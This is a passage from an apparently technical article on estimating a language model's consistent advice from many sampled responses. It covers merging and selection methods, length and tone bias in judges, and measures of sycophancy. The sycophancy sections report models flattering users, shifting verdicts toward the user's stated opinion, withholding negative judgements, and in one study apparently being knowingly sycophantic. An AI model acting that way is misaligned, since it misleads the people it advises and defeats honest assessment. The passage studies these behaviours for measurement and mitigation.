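All the rules that select a response ignore whatever the other responses say. Atomic Self-Consistency combines parts of several responses:

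1. Split each response into sentences, and treat each sentence as a claim.
2. Group sentences that have similar embeddings.
3. Discard the groups that contain too few sentences.
4. Take the longest sentence from each remaining group, and have the model write one answer from these sentences.

In the five-response example, "wait" appears in four responses, while "save more" and "test the business part-time" each appear in three. The other four claims appear once each. If the investigator keeps only claims found in more than half the responses, the merged answer is "Wait, save more and test the business part-time", which has the same content as response A.

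Thirukovalluru and colleagues merged 50 ChatGPT responses to each question in ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers require several facts. They scored each answer by having a separate model look for the correct facts in it. Merged answers scored 32.2, compared with 29.3 for a single response and 30.9 for the response that contained the most common claims. The merged answers were also longer, averaging 101 words instead of 56. Length alone can't explain the gain, because the longest of the 50 responses scored only 28.8.

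However, most of the gain didn't depend on choosing recurrent claims. When the researchers merged the same number of randomly chosen groups, the score was nearly as high, at 31.8. Recurrence mattered much more for QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, where recurrent items scored 26.2 compared with 14.1 for random ones.

Two steps in the method could distort an account of consistent intent. The first is using the longest sentence to represent each group, because that sentence often contains a detail that the others lack. Suppose 12 responses say "Save more before you leave" and a thirteenth says "Save more before you leave, and pause your pension contributions to get there sooner." The merged answer may then include the pension advice, even though only one response gave it. The second step is the merging instruction for ASQA, which tells the model to "add any missing details".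 This may help a user who wants a complete answer, but it can add content that the samples didn't contain. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the answer to a question about a novel names the main character's father, whose name appears in none of the sentences supplied.

### Endorsement by the other responses

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning*, compared selection and merging using the same claim scores. Their method first has the model list the facts in each of ten responses. For each fact, the model then takes each of the other responses as true and decides whether the fact is true, false or inconclusive. The endorsement score of fact $f$ from response $i$ is the share of other responses that support it:

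$$g(f) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k \neq i} e(f, y^{(k)})$$

where $e$ is 1 if response $k$ supports the fact and 0 otherwise. The selecting version returns the response whose facts have the highest average score. The rewriting version collects the facts with high scores, removes duplicates, and asks the model to answer the original question again with these facts in the prompt.

Wang's team tested both selection and rewriting on requests for short biographies of 183 people. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 53.2% of the facts in an ordinary response were correct. Selection raised this to 58.2% and rewriting to 67.7%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 63.1%, 66.5% and 73.1%. A selected response keeps its own errors, whereas rewriting can leave them out and use well-supported facts from all ten responses. Rewriting had a smaller advantage on TriviaQA, where answers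 contained about five facts instead of 15 to 20.

In the job example, "wait" has an endorsement score of 0.75 in the responses that contain it, while "save more" and "test the business part-time" each score 0.50. B and D tie for the highest average, at 0.63, followed by A at 0.58. Averaging favours short responses that contain little besides the most popular claim. A ranks first on overlap, C on coverage, and B and D on endorsement. All four responses tell the user to wait, so the choice of rule changes the details of the account but not its main advice.

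An endorsement score treats silence and disagreement alike, so the investigator still has to count them separately, as with any split into claims.

### A real response or a merged one

A selected response is something the model produced, so anyone can check it against the record. But it also keeps the style of that one sample. If response A opens with "What an exciting idea", a reader who sees only A may take the enthusiasm for part of the model's usual message, even if no other response has it. The reader may make the same mistake with A's incidental claims.

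Merging removes the quirks of individual responses but replaces them with the style of whatever wrote the merged text. It can also create combinations of claims that are rare or absent in the samples. In the five-response example, claims 1, 2 and 3 each appear in more than half of the responses, but only two of the five, A and C, contain all three. A merged answer makes that combination look typical. If there were only three responses, one with claims 1 and 2, one with claims 1 and 3, and one with claims 2 and 3, each claim would appear in two of them, but no response would contain all three.

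The merged answer may not even make sense. Consider three invented responses:

- "Six months of savings is enough and the idea is sound, so leave."
- "Six months of savings is enough, but the idea is weak, so stay."
- "The idea is sound, but six months of savings isn't enough, so stay."

Two of the three responses say that the savings are enough, two say that the idea is sound, and two say to stay. An answer that merged the majority claims would state that the savings are enough and the idea is sound, and then advise the user against leaving. That answer would be incoherent even though each response is coherent. Political theorists call this problem the discursive dilemma.

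For a study of consistent intent, a list of claims with their counts is usually better than either kind of text. In the example, the list would be "wait" (4 of 5), "save more" (3 of 5) and "test the business part-time" (3 of 5), with A as an illustration and a note that two responses contained all three. Anyone who needs a prose summary can write one from this list and check that each statement is supported by a count. A real study would need far more than five responses to estimate the rates.

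### When the responses form two camps

A single account is most misleading when the responses fall into two opposed groups. Suppose 10 of 20 responses say "not yet", 9 say "yes" and 1 says "it depends". Let the similarity be 1 between responses that give the same advice, 0 between "yes" and "not yet", and 0.6 between "it depends" and either of them. These numbers are invented, but a hedged response often shares material with both sides.

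The average similarity to the other 19 responses is then 0.51 for a "not yet", 0.45 for a "yes" and 0.60 for the "it depends". Minimum Bayes risk decoding therefore returns the hedged response, although the model gave that advice only once. The exponential score from Latent Self-Consistency corrects this, giving about 4.1 to a "not yet", 3.8 to a "yes" and 3.3 to the "it depends" from the same similarities. A majority vote also returns "not yet", as does Embedding-Based Agreement if its groups match the advice. None of these results shows that nearly half of the responses said "yes".

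Merging can hide the split in two ways, depending on the threshold. If the rule keeps only claims found in over half of the responses, it drops both "not yet" and "yes", because neither appears in more than ten. The merged account then contains only the advice common to both groups of responses, such as "talk to an accountant", and nothing about whether to leave the job. If the threshold is lower, both recommendations pass and the model has to reconcile them, perhaps by writing that waiting is safer but there is a good case for leaving now. A reader would conclude that the model gives balanced advice, when 19 of 20 users would have received a firm recommendation either to wait or to leave.

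The investigator should report the distribution of answers instead of a single account in three situations:

- The leading answer falls short of the threshold set for consistent intent.
- The lead is small enough to be due to chance.
- The minority answer matters in its own right, as it does when checking a model against a behavioural specification.

Chance can produce larger leads than many people expect. In the original example, "not yet" led "yes" by 13 to 5. If the two answers were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur in about 10% of samples of 18 responses. A lead of 10 to 9 is no evidence of which answer is more common.

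A useful report includes the count for each kind of advice, the margin of error and one typical response from each group. The selection rules work better within a group than across the whole set, because responses in the same group already agree on the main point. The investigator can also count claims within each group. For example, "save more" might appear in most of the "not yet" responses and none of the "yes" responses.

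Before pooling the responses, the investigator should also check whether the answers vary with the wording of the prompt. Suppose the 20 responses came from two wordings, one producing 9 "not yet" and 1 "yes", and the other producing 1 "not yet", 8 "yes" and 1 "it depends". The model is then fairly consistent under each wording, but the near-even total doesn't describe its answers to either one. In that case, the report should give a separate distribution for each wording.

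## Removing the effects of length and tone

A long response can dominate an account of a model's advice because it contains more claims. Three of the seven different claims in the five invented responses A to E appear only in C, so a rule that merged every claim would take nearly half of its answer from C.

Length also affects which response looks most typical, and the similarity measure determines whether long or short responses benefit. Recall, which measures how much of the other responses a candidate covers, favours long responses such as C. Precision, which measures how much of the candidate's own content appears in the others, favours short ones such as B and D, which score 0.63 compared with 0.29 for C.

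*Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) concludes that minimum Bayes risk decoding inherits the length bias of its similarity measure. For translations from Danish into Esperanto, ordinary samples averaged 11.7 tokens. Translations chosen using a measure weighted towards recall averaged 12.5 tokens, and those chosen using a version weighted towards precision averaged 10.6.

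An obvious remedy is to score each pair in both directions and take the harmonic mean. This works well for the five job responses, since it selects A. It reduced the bias in the translation experiments, but the chosen translations were still slightly shorter than ordinary samples in all four language pairs that Müller and Sennrich list.

Chat models show the same pattern. The embedding measure that lowered scores in Wu and colleagues' experiments also tended to select longer responses. Picking the longest of 30 responses lowered the average score by 3.5 points on a test that adjusts for length.

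A selection rule can inherit preferences for things other than length. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) found in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that automatic measures overrate translations chosen by the same measure or a similar one. Human raters judged translations chosen with a single measure no better than the model's default output, but preferred those chosen by averaging the rankings from several measures. An investigator should therefore not confirm that a response is typical with the same measure used to select it.

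### Counting claims within length bands

The simplest correction is to sort the responses by length and report each claim's frequency separately for long and short ones. Suppose that 10 of the 20 job responses are long and 10 are short, with these invented counts:

| Claim | Long responses | Short responses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not yet" | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 65% |
| "Find a paying customer before you resign" | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 45% |

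The main advice hardly varies with length, but the advice about a customer nearly always comes in a long response. If length made no difference, a gap as large as 8 long responses to 1 short one would arise in only about 0.5% of such samples. The overall figure of 45% therefore depends on the mix of lengths. At the same rates, it would be 63% with 15 long responses and 5 short ones, and 28% with 5 long and 15 short. A model update that only made answers longer could look as if it had changed the advice.

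Short responses also show what the model includes when it has little room. A claim that appears in most of them is probably central to its advice. But an omission doesn't show that a claim is unimportant, since a short response that leaves out the customer doesn't imply that the user can do without one.

Each band needs plenty of responses. With only ten in a band, a result of 7 of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The investigator should also fix the boundary between bands before looking at the claims, for instance at the median length, because a boundary chosen afterwards can easily make a difference look large.

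### Setting the length term to zero

Regression uses the exact length of every response instead of sorting them into bands. The best-known example is the length adjustment in AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses with those of a baseline model. The judge tends to prefer longer responses, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what it would have preferred if both responses had been equally long. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, they model the probability that the judge prefers $m$ as

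$$\text{logistic}\!\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{s.d. of the difference}}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\right)$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two responses. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, turns any number $u$ into a probability. The first term captures how good the models are overall. In the second, $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect, and the tanh function levels off, so that a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The third allows for prompts that the baseline finds hard. After fitting the equation to the judge's past decisions, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

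The correction was tested by telling the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. For one version of GPT-4, changing only this instruction moved the ordinary win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The corrected ranking of models also agreed more closely with human votes, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94, although the evidence for that improvement is weaker (p = 0.07).

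The human votes came from Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its own correction, called style control, first appeared in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group that then ran the site. The fuller description is by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The leaderboard already used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $k$ a strength $\beta_k$ and predicts votes from the difference. Style control adds a second term:

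$$P(\text{A wins}) = \text{logistic}\bigl(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\bigr)$$

Here $z$ holds the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so a gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than one between 500 and 520. Length had the largest effect of the four features. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

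The equation can include tone in the same way. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and a five-level sentiment scale from very negative to very positive. Leaderboards have since used the approach to control for influences other than style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that also controls for loading time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site added terms for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation.

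All these equations predict which answer a judge or voter prefers. A study of consistent intent needs one that predicts whether a response contains a given claim:

$$P(\text{claim in response } i) = \text{logistic}(\alpha + \beta\,\ell_i)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$ minus some reference length. Setting $\ell_i$ to zero gives the claim's estimated frequency at the reference length. With the invented counts above, and a reference length halfway between the two bands, the estimate is 65% for "not yet" and 40% for the advice about a customer. The second figure is misleading on its own, since it describes a medium-length response that the model may never write. The investigator should report $\beta$, or the rates at two lengths, alongside it.

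### Holding style fixed

The investigator can also make all the responses similar in style by asking for a single 100-word paragraph in a neutral tone. This takes little effort, but it changes the prompt, so the advice may change as well. It leaves many habits of style in place, too. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers that could still identify a response's source model after such instructions.

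Rewriting the original responses avoids changing the prompt, but a rewriting model rarely changes only what the investigator asks it to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to cancel these extra changes when measuring how much a property of a response, such as its length, affects a reward model's score. Comparing ordinary long and short responses would not isolate the effect of length, because the two groups also differ in other ways. Comparing a response with its rewritten version would not isolate it either, because only the rewritten version contains the rewriter's extra changes.

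Their solution is to rewrite twice. Let $R$ be the reward, and let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be response $y$ rewritten to have the property ($w = 1$) or lack it ($w = 0$). For a response that starts with the property, the estimated effect is

$$R\bigl(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\bigr) - R\bigl(\text{Re}(y, 0)\bigr)$$

Both versions in this comparison have been through the rewriter, so both should contain the changes it tends to introduce. For responses that start without the property, the method uses the same procedure with the direction of each rewrite reversed. It then averages all the estimates.

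Reber and colleagues tested the method by measuring the effect of beginning a film review with a vowel, which should be zero. They added typing errors only to the reviews that began with a vowel. In one example, the original scored −7.6, and GPT-4o's rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors, so comparing only these two scores would wrongly attribute the two-point difference to the opening vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the researchers added more typing errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

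The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score separately from the property under study. Both assumptions are doubtful for length. A rewriter has to drop content to shorten a response and invent content to lengthen it, and these errors won't cancel.

For the job question, every response should go through the rewriter, including those already in the desired style. Otherwise the rewritten responses will differ from the untouched ones in ways unrelated to the model's advice. Someone should also compare the claims before and after rewriting, because a 60-word version of response C can't keep all six claims, and which ones remain would depend on the rewriter.

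### The warm and cold test

Rewriting can also show whether tone distorts the extraction of content. The test compares warm and cold versions of the same advice:

1. Choose responses that cover each kind of advice and a range of tones.
2. Have a model rewrite each warm response coldly and each cold one warmly, keeping the recommendation, its strength and its conditions.
3. Rewrite each result back to its original tone, as in RATE.
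4. Extract the content of both rewritten versions and compare.
5. Where the results differ, ask someone who hasn't seen the labels whether the two texts give the same advice.

The last step separates extraction errors from rewriting errors. If the reader finds the same advice in both versions, the extraction method responded to tone. If the advice differs, the rewriter changed it, and the pair can't be used to test the extraction method.

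Suppose readers agree that both versions mean "not yet" in 40 pairs, but a program labels 39 of the cold versions "not yet" and only 33 of the warm ones. Tone alone would then have lowered the measured rate by 15 percentage points, and the investigator should fix the labelling before drawing conclusions about warm responses.

The instruction should ask for warmth rather than a positive response. When Reber and colleagues asked for more positive film reviews, GPT-4o changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie". That suited their purpose, but here the same instruction could change "not yet" to "yes". A polite rewrite may also change "wait" to "I'd probably wait", which matters if the study measures the strength of the advice.

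### When content causes style

The main objection to all these corrections is that a response's length may result from its content. A response may be long because it includes caveats to its advice. Adjusting it to a short length would then remove the caveats and make the advice look simpler than it is.

Dubois and colleagues found a version of this problem when they tried to cheat their own benchmark. They cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where a response was much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The uncorrected win rate for these mostly useless responses was 3.7%. The regression attributed the failures to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Penalising large length effects when fitting the regression reduced this to 12.2%, still far too high.

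Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in style control. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and a regression on past votes can't isolate how much of the answer's success is due to length. Arena gives the same warning about tone, since positive answers may also be better.

An experiment can separate the two explanations. In the length-band example, the advice to find a customer appeared in 80% of long responses and 10% of short ones. Perhaps long responses simply have room for it. Or perhaps the model sometimes has this reservation, and writes more when it does. The investigator can ask for short responses in one set of samples and long responses in another, then count how often the claim appears:

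| Explanation | Expected rate when the prompt asks for long responses | Expected rate when it asks for short ones |
|---|---|---|
| Length makes room for the claim | 80% | 10% |
| The reservation makes the response longer | 45% | 45% |

Forty responses of each length would usually be enough to tell these patterns apart, though the true pattern may fall between them. The short limit must leave room for the claim and any reservation, and a ten-word limit would exclude almost all reservations. Dubois and colleagues used a suitable instruction, which asks the model to be as concise as possible "while still providing all the necessary information". The investigator should also check that the share of "not yet" responses stays about the same, in case the instruction affects the advice.

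A second check is to change the facts so that the reservation no longer applies, for example by having the user mention that a customer has already signed a contract. If the responses become much shorter, the reservation probably made the original ones long. The changed prompt describes a different situation, so its responses should stay out of the main counts.

If these checks suggest that the content causes the length, the investigator should leave the claim's frequency unadjusted and report the reservation as part of the advice. The same applies to tone. A model that is warm only when it says "yes" may be expressing approval, and removing the warmth could hide how strongly it recommends leaving. Asking the model for a neutral tone shows whether it still makes the recommendation.

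### Length and tone biases in judges

Investigators often use a judge or reward model to compare responses, but these models' scores also depend on style. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, four of them at or near the top of current rankings. All five were biased by length, but in different directions.

For each school mathematics problem in the test, the reward model chose between a correct answer and an incorrect one. The correct answer was either ordinary (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words), and an unbiased reward model would do equally well with both. The oldest of the five models did no better than chance when the correct answer was ordinary, but often picked it when it was verbose. Several newer models did worse with verbose answers, apparently because their developers had trained them not to prefer longer answers and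 had overcorrected. The rewriting itself might also explain some of this drop, since only the verbose answers had been through a rewriter.

Reber and colleagues also found that simple comparisons exaggerate the length bias of reward models. For several leading models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller after double rewriting. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that a judge favours long responses and apply a standard penalty, because this would make the bias worse for some current reward models.

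Hedging had a more uniform effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. If a reward model with this bias were used to pick one response to illustrate "not yet", it would tend to choose "Wait" over "I'd probably wait", even if most of the responses were hedged.

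The order of options also changed results, by 2% to 28%. The reward models were sensitive to the writing styles of particular language models. The correlation between the reward and how closely a text resembled a given model's writing averaged about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. This sensitivity matters most when an investigator uses one judge to compare several models.

Fein and colleagues could reduce some of these biases without retraining. They took the reward model's internal values for pairs of responses that differed in one property, such as verbosity, and found the average difference between them. This gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. For a new response with internal values $h$, they removed the part that lies along that direction:

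$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The method reduced the biases for length and hedging in all five reward models, and the order bias in three. In a test that picked the best of 64 responses to a prompt, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. With the length correction, accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed about the same, at 69.3% compared with 70.1% without it. According to Fein and colleagues, sensitivity to particular writing styles has no simple fix because it is entangled with the content of the text. The method also requires access to the reward model's internal values.

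These biases may also affect the responses, because developers use reward models to train language models. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that language models' benchmark scores depended less on length if their reward models were good at preferring a concise good answer to a verbose bad one. This is only a correlation, and Fein and colleagues did not study how far the biases they measured carry over into trained models. If a reward model's bias against hedging does carry over, it will make all 20 responses to the job question sound more certain, and comparing the responses won't reveal the bias.

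## Removing sycophancy, which extra samples leave in place

Suppose the user in the job example also states an opinion. One version of the prompt ends "I think I should leave" and another ends "I think I should stay." These are opposed framings, meaning that they differ only in the user's opinion. The table shows invented counts for 20 responses to each, along with the earlier counts for the neutral prompt.

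| Opinion in the prompt | "Yes" | "Not yet" | "It depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| None | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 17 | 2 |

An investigator who sampled only the first prompt would conclude that the model usually recommends leaving, and more samples wouldn't correct the mistake. Going from 20 responses to 200 would cut the standard error of the "yes" share from 0.11 to 0.03, but the share would stay near 0.60.

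If a developer uses a vote to choose the reply the user sees, extra samples make the problem worse. If 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 are the true rates under the first prompt, a single response has a 60% chance of advising the eager user to leave. That chance rises to about 91% for the winner of a 20-response vote and practically 100% for the winner of a 200-response vote.

Under the opposite framing, the "yes" share drops from 0.60 to 0.05, which exposes the sycophancy. The shift of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.12. Averaging the two framings gives 0.325 "yes" and 0.575 "not yet", close to the neutral framing's 0.25 and 0.65.

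The average share of "yes" answers is still somewhat high because the two opinions don't have equal effects. Wanting to leave raises the share by 0.35, but wanting to stay lowers it by only 0.20, since a share of 0.25 can't fall by more than 0.25. Averaging log-odds instead of shares allows for this and gives 0.22. But that figure depends heavily on the single "yes" in the last row, and a second "yes" there would have raised it to 0.29.

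*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance. If two prompts differ only in the preference the user reveals, the answers should mean the same thing. This requirement can't apply to individual pairs of sampled responses, because even identical prompts produce different advice. In the example, two responses from opposite framings disagree about 70% of the time, but two responses from the same framing already disagree about 40% of the time on average. Instead, the share of each kind of advice should stay the same across framings.

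### Scoring the shift

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn this contrast into a score. They choose one answer as a reference, such as "yes". With $P_+$ for the probability of that answer when the user leans towards it, and $P_-$ for its probability when the user leans away, the score is

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P_+ + \tau}{P_- + \tau}$$

where $\tau$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A score of zero means that the user's opinion makes no difference. A positive score means that the model tends to follow the user, and a negative score means that it tends to go against the user. In the job example, "yes" is 12 times as common when the user wants to leave, so $S = \log_{10} 12 \approx 1.08$.

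The method needs no correct answers or judge model. Bhalla and Gligorić took 500 items from each of three sources: posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, pairs of answers from which the model picks the better one, and debate questions such as "Do video games make kids smarter?" They added an opinion to each item, varying its certainty ("maybe", "probably", "certainly") and its form (a statement, a question, or an instruction such as "Consider that..."). Six models replied with a single token at temperature zero, so the probabilities are shares of prompts. A study of one question would use shares of repeated responses instead.

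The average scores were all positive except Claude Haiku 4.5's on the debate questions, which was slightly negative. On the moral judgements, they ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, so Sonnet gave the reference answer roughly 1.3 times as often when the user leaned towards it, and Mistral roughly 3.3 times as often. Mistral averaged 1.35 when choosing between two answers.

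Opinions expressed with more certainty usually had a larger effect, and instructions had the most consistent effect. When Llama 4 Scout chose between answers, its score for instructions rose from 0.28 at the lowest level of certainty to 1.83 at the highest, while questions had almost no effect. The mildest instructions ended with "will you?" or "won't you?" and the stronger ones didn't, so this comparison can't separate the effect of certainty from the effect of form.

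The score also depends on which answer is the reference. With "not yet" as the reference, the job example gives $\log_{10}(0.85/0.30) \approx 0.45$, less than half the score for "yes", although the responses are the same and the shift in shares is 0.55 for both answers. When $P_-$ is close to zero, the score mostly reflects the choice of $\tau$. Mistral's highest score was 5.97, which is possible only if it almost never gave the reference answer when the user leaned away from it. With $\tau = 0.001$, the same replies would have scored about 3. An investigator should therefore report the two shares along with the score.

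### Other kinds of social pressure

A user can also influence an answer by sounding upset or asking for reassurance. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) presents each situation in eight versions. The table adapts these versions to the job question, with invented wording.

| Version | Addition to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Neutral | (none) |
| High confidence | "I'm certain that I should leave." |
| Hedged | "I could be wrong, but I think I should leave." |
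| Validation-seeking | "I really need to hear that leaving is reasonable." |
| Social consensus | "Everyone I've asked thinks I should leave." |
| Emotional pressure | "I've been very upset about this decision." |
| Counter-framing | "There may be good reasons to stay that I'm missing." |
| Anti-sycophancy | "Judge this independently, even if you disagree with me." |

Each response gets a 1 if it affirms the user's view and a 0 otherwise. The sensitivity score for a situation is the average difference between the labels over all 28 pairs of versions. If $k$ of the eight responses affirm the user, the score works out as

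$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

which is 0.25 when one version differs from the other seven and reaches its maximum of 0.57 when the versions split evenly.

Huang and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on requests for advice, Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and statements that rested on unsupported assumptions. Asking for validation raised the rate of affirming responses by 22 percentage points for the statements and 15 for the Reddit posts. Other phrasings of the same request, tested on a subset of items, raised it by 20 and 14 points respectively. Emotional pressure added about 5 points for the Reddit posts and almost nothing for the statements. An instruction to judge independently lowered the rate by 20 points for the statements but only 4 for the Reddit posts.

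The sensitivity score counts shifts away from the user's view as well as towards it. A model that responds to a request for independent judgement can therefore score as more sensitive than one that ignores the request. For a study of sycophancy, the change from the neutral version to each other version is more informative.

### Praise that every user receives

A model that affirms the user in all eight versions has a sensitivity of zero, and so does a model that never affirms the user. On the advice questions, Llama 3.1 8B affirmed 67% of users in the neutral version, yet its average sensitivity was only 0.12.

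Contrasts between framings can't detect flattery that every user receives. Consider how often responses praise the user's planning. Let $b$ be the rate that the plan deserves, $c$ the extra praise that every user gets, and $s$ the change due to the user's opinion. In a simple additive model, the rates under the opposed framings are

$$r_{\text{leave}} = b + c + s, \qquad r_{\text{stay}} = b + c - s$$

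The rates under the two opposed framings differ by $2s$ and average $b + c$, so neither the difference nor the average separates deserved praise from flattery. For example, if all 40 responses across both framings praise the user for thinking carefully, the shift is zero and the average is 100%.

To find $c$, an investigator can change the plan while keeping the user's stated opinion the same. For example, the user might describe a business with no product, no customers and no savings behind it. If the model still praises the user's careful planning, the praise gives no information about the plan and should be left out of an account of the model's assessment. If the praise disappears, it probably reflected the details of the original plan. The same test works for the advice. A model that recommended leaving even under the hopeless plan would have a general bias towards "yes", which could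 remain the same regardless of the user's stated opinion.

### Choosing a baseline

A user who states no opinion may still put pressure on the model, so the neutral prompt may be an imperfect baseline. For example, someone who asks whether to leave a job and start a business is probably tempted to do it. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, found that models judge a person more gently when that person is the user, even if the text is the same.

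Seven models received 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions. In the first stage, each model was asked, in five neutral wordings, to comment on each post as the work of an unnamed narrator or anonymous writer. Its most common verdict was taken as its independent judgement. In the second stage, the model received the same post as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 labelled the stance of each response, ignoring tone, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

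Llama 3.3 70B judged 175 of the 200 narrators to be in the wrong, but withheld that judgement from 81 of them (46.3%) when the narrator was the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, withholding 52 of 188 negative judgements (27.7%). Models rarely became harsher towards the user, but they could only do so on the few posts where they had cleared the narrator in the first stage. Claude, for instance, had cleared only 12.

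The wording of the neutral requests mattered much less. For the six models with published figures, an average of 88% to 97% of the wordings produced the majority verdict on the conflicts, and 82% to 92% did so on the opinions. A study that varied only the wording would therefore have found fairly stable judgements and missed the effect of making the narrator the user.

Models withheld negative judgements more often when a system prompt described the user as lonely, distressed or joyful, with average increases of 12.9, 10.3 and 7.8 percentage points respectively. On the opinion posts, negative moods mostly led models to avoid taking a position. For posts that GPT-4o had disagreed with in the first stage, describing the user as angry raised its rate of noncommittal responses by 63 points. The labels for the job question should therefore distinguish an "it depends" that states conditions from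 a response that only offers sympathy.

The two stages differed in their prompts as well as in whose post it was. The first-stage prompt included a request for a comment or evaluation, while the second-stage prompt contained only the post. Some opinion posts contain no question, so a model that replied with sympathy may not have read them as requests for a verdict. Including the same request in both stages would remove this difference.

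Each possible baseline has drawbacks:

- **No stated opinion.** This resembles a prompt that a real user might send, but the model may still guess what the user hopes to hear.
- **The average of opposed opinions.** This doesn't require a perfectly neutral prompt, but it cancels sycophancy only when the two opinions have equal and opposite effects. It also describes no actual user, since each one has at most one of the two opinions.
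- **A third-person account.** "A person with six months of savings is thinking of leaving a job" removes the user's stake in the answer. But it also changes the situation, and a model may reasonably be blunter about a stranger than towards the person it is advising.

For the job question, the prompt with no opinion is a sensible main baseline, with the other two as checks. If "not yet" leads under all three, the choice of baseline hardly affects the conclusion. If the leading answer differs between prompts, the investigator should report the difference, because no formula can determine which baseline is right.

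Correcting for sycophancy also doesn't change the answers given to users who are eager to leave. With a threshold of 60%, "not yet" qualifies under the neutral prompt (0.65) and when the user wants to stay (0.85), but not when the user wants to leave (0.30). "Not yet" is therefore not the model's consistent intent across any stated range that includes eager users.

### Hiding the user's side

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, changed which side the user was on without changing the facts. They wrote 60 disputes, each with an account from each party, and put both accounts in every prompt. They used both assignments of the labels "my side" and "their side" and both orders of the accounts, which gave 240 prompts.

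The labels changed the log-odds of siding with a given party by an average of 16.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. A change of 9.3 is enough to take a model from siding with someone 1% of the time to 99% of the time. GPT-4.1 also favoured the other party in a minority of disputes. An average near zero could therefore hide strong biases in both directions, so the investigator should examine each question separately.

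Telling the models not to be sycophantic worked badly. Qwen still strongly favoured the user, while GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favoured the other party by 5.9. Bhalla and Gligorić tried a similar instruction on the debate questions. It made Llama 4 Scout follow the user more and pushed two of the Claude models towards disagreement.

In self-blinding, a model sends the dispute to a fresh copy of itself, with random letters in place of "my" and "their", and reads the copy's verdict before answering, so it doesn't have to pretend not to know who the user is. The models rarely used this option well on their own, so Christian and Mazor supplied the blinded verdicts. This made the bias much smaller but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. They interpret this gap as evidence that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic.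 The gap shows that the model used the verdict selectively, but it doesn't show why.

An investigator can skip the final step and count the blinded responses directly. Blinding the job question means deleting a sentence such as "I've already drafted my resignation letter and I can't wait" and keeping the savings figure. The shortened prompt must go into a new conversation. In a related experiment, Christian and Mazor showed GPT-4.1 a full prompt, followed by a version without the race and gender details, and told it to consider only the second. Its average error relative to the truly blinded answers was 7.25 in log-odds, compared with 3.85 when it received no special instruction.

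### Reasoning can reduce sycophancy and hide it

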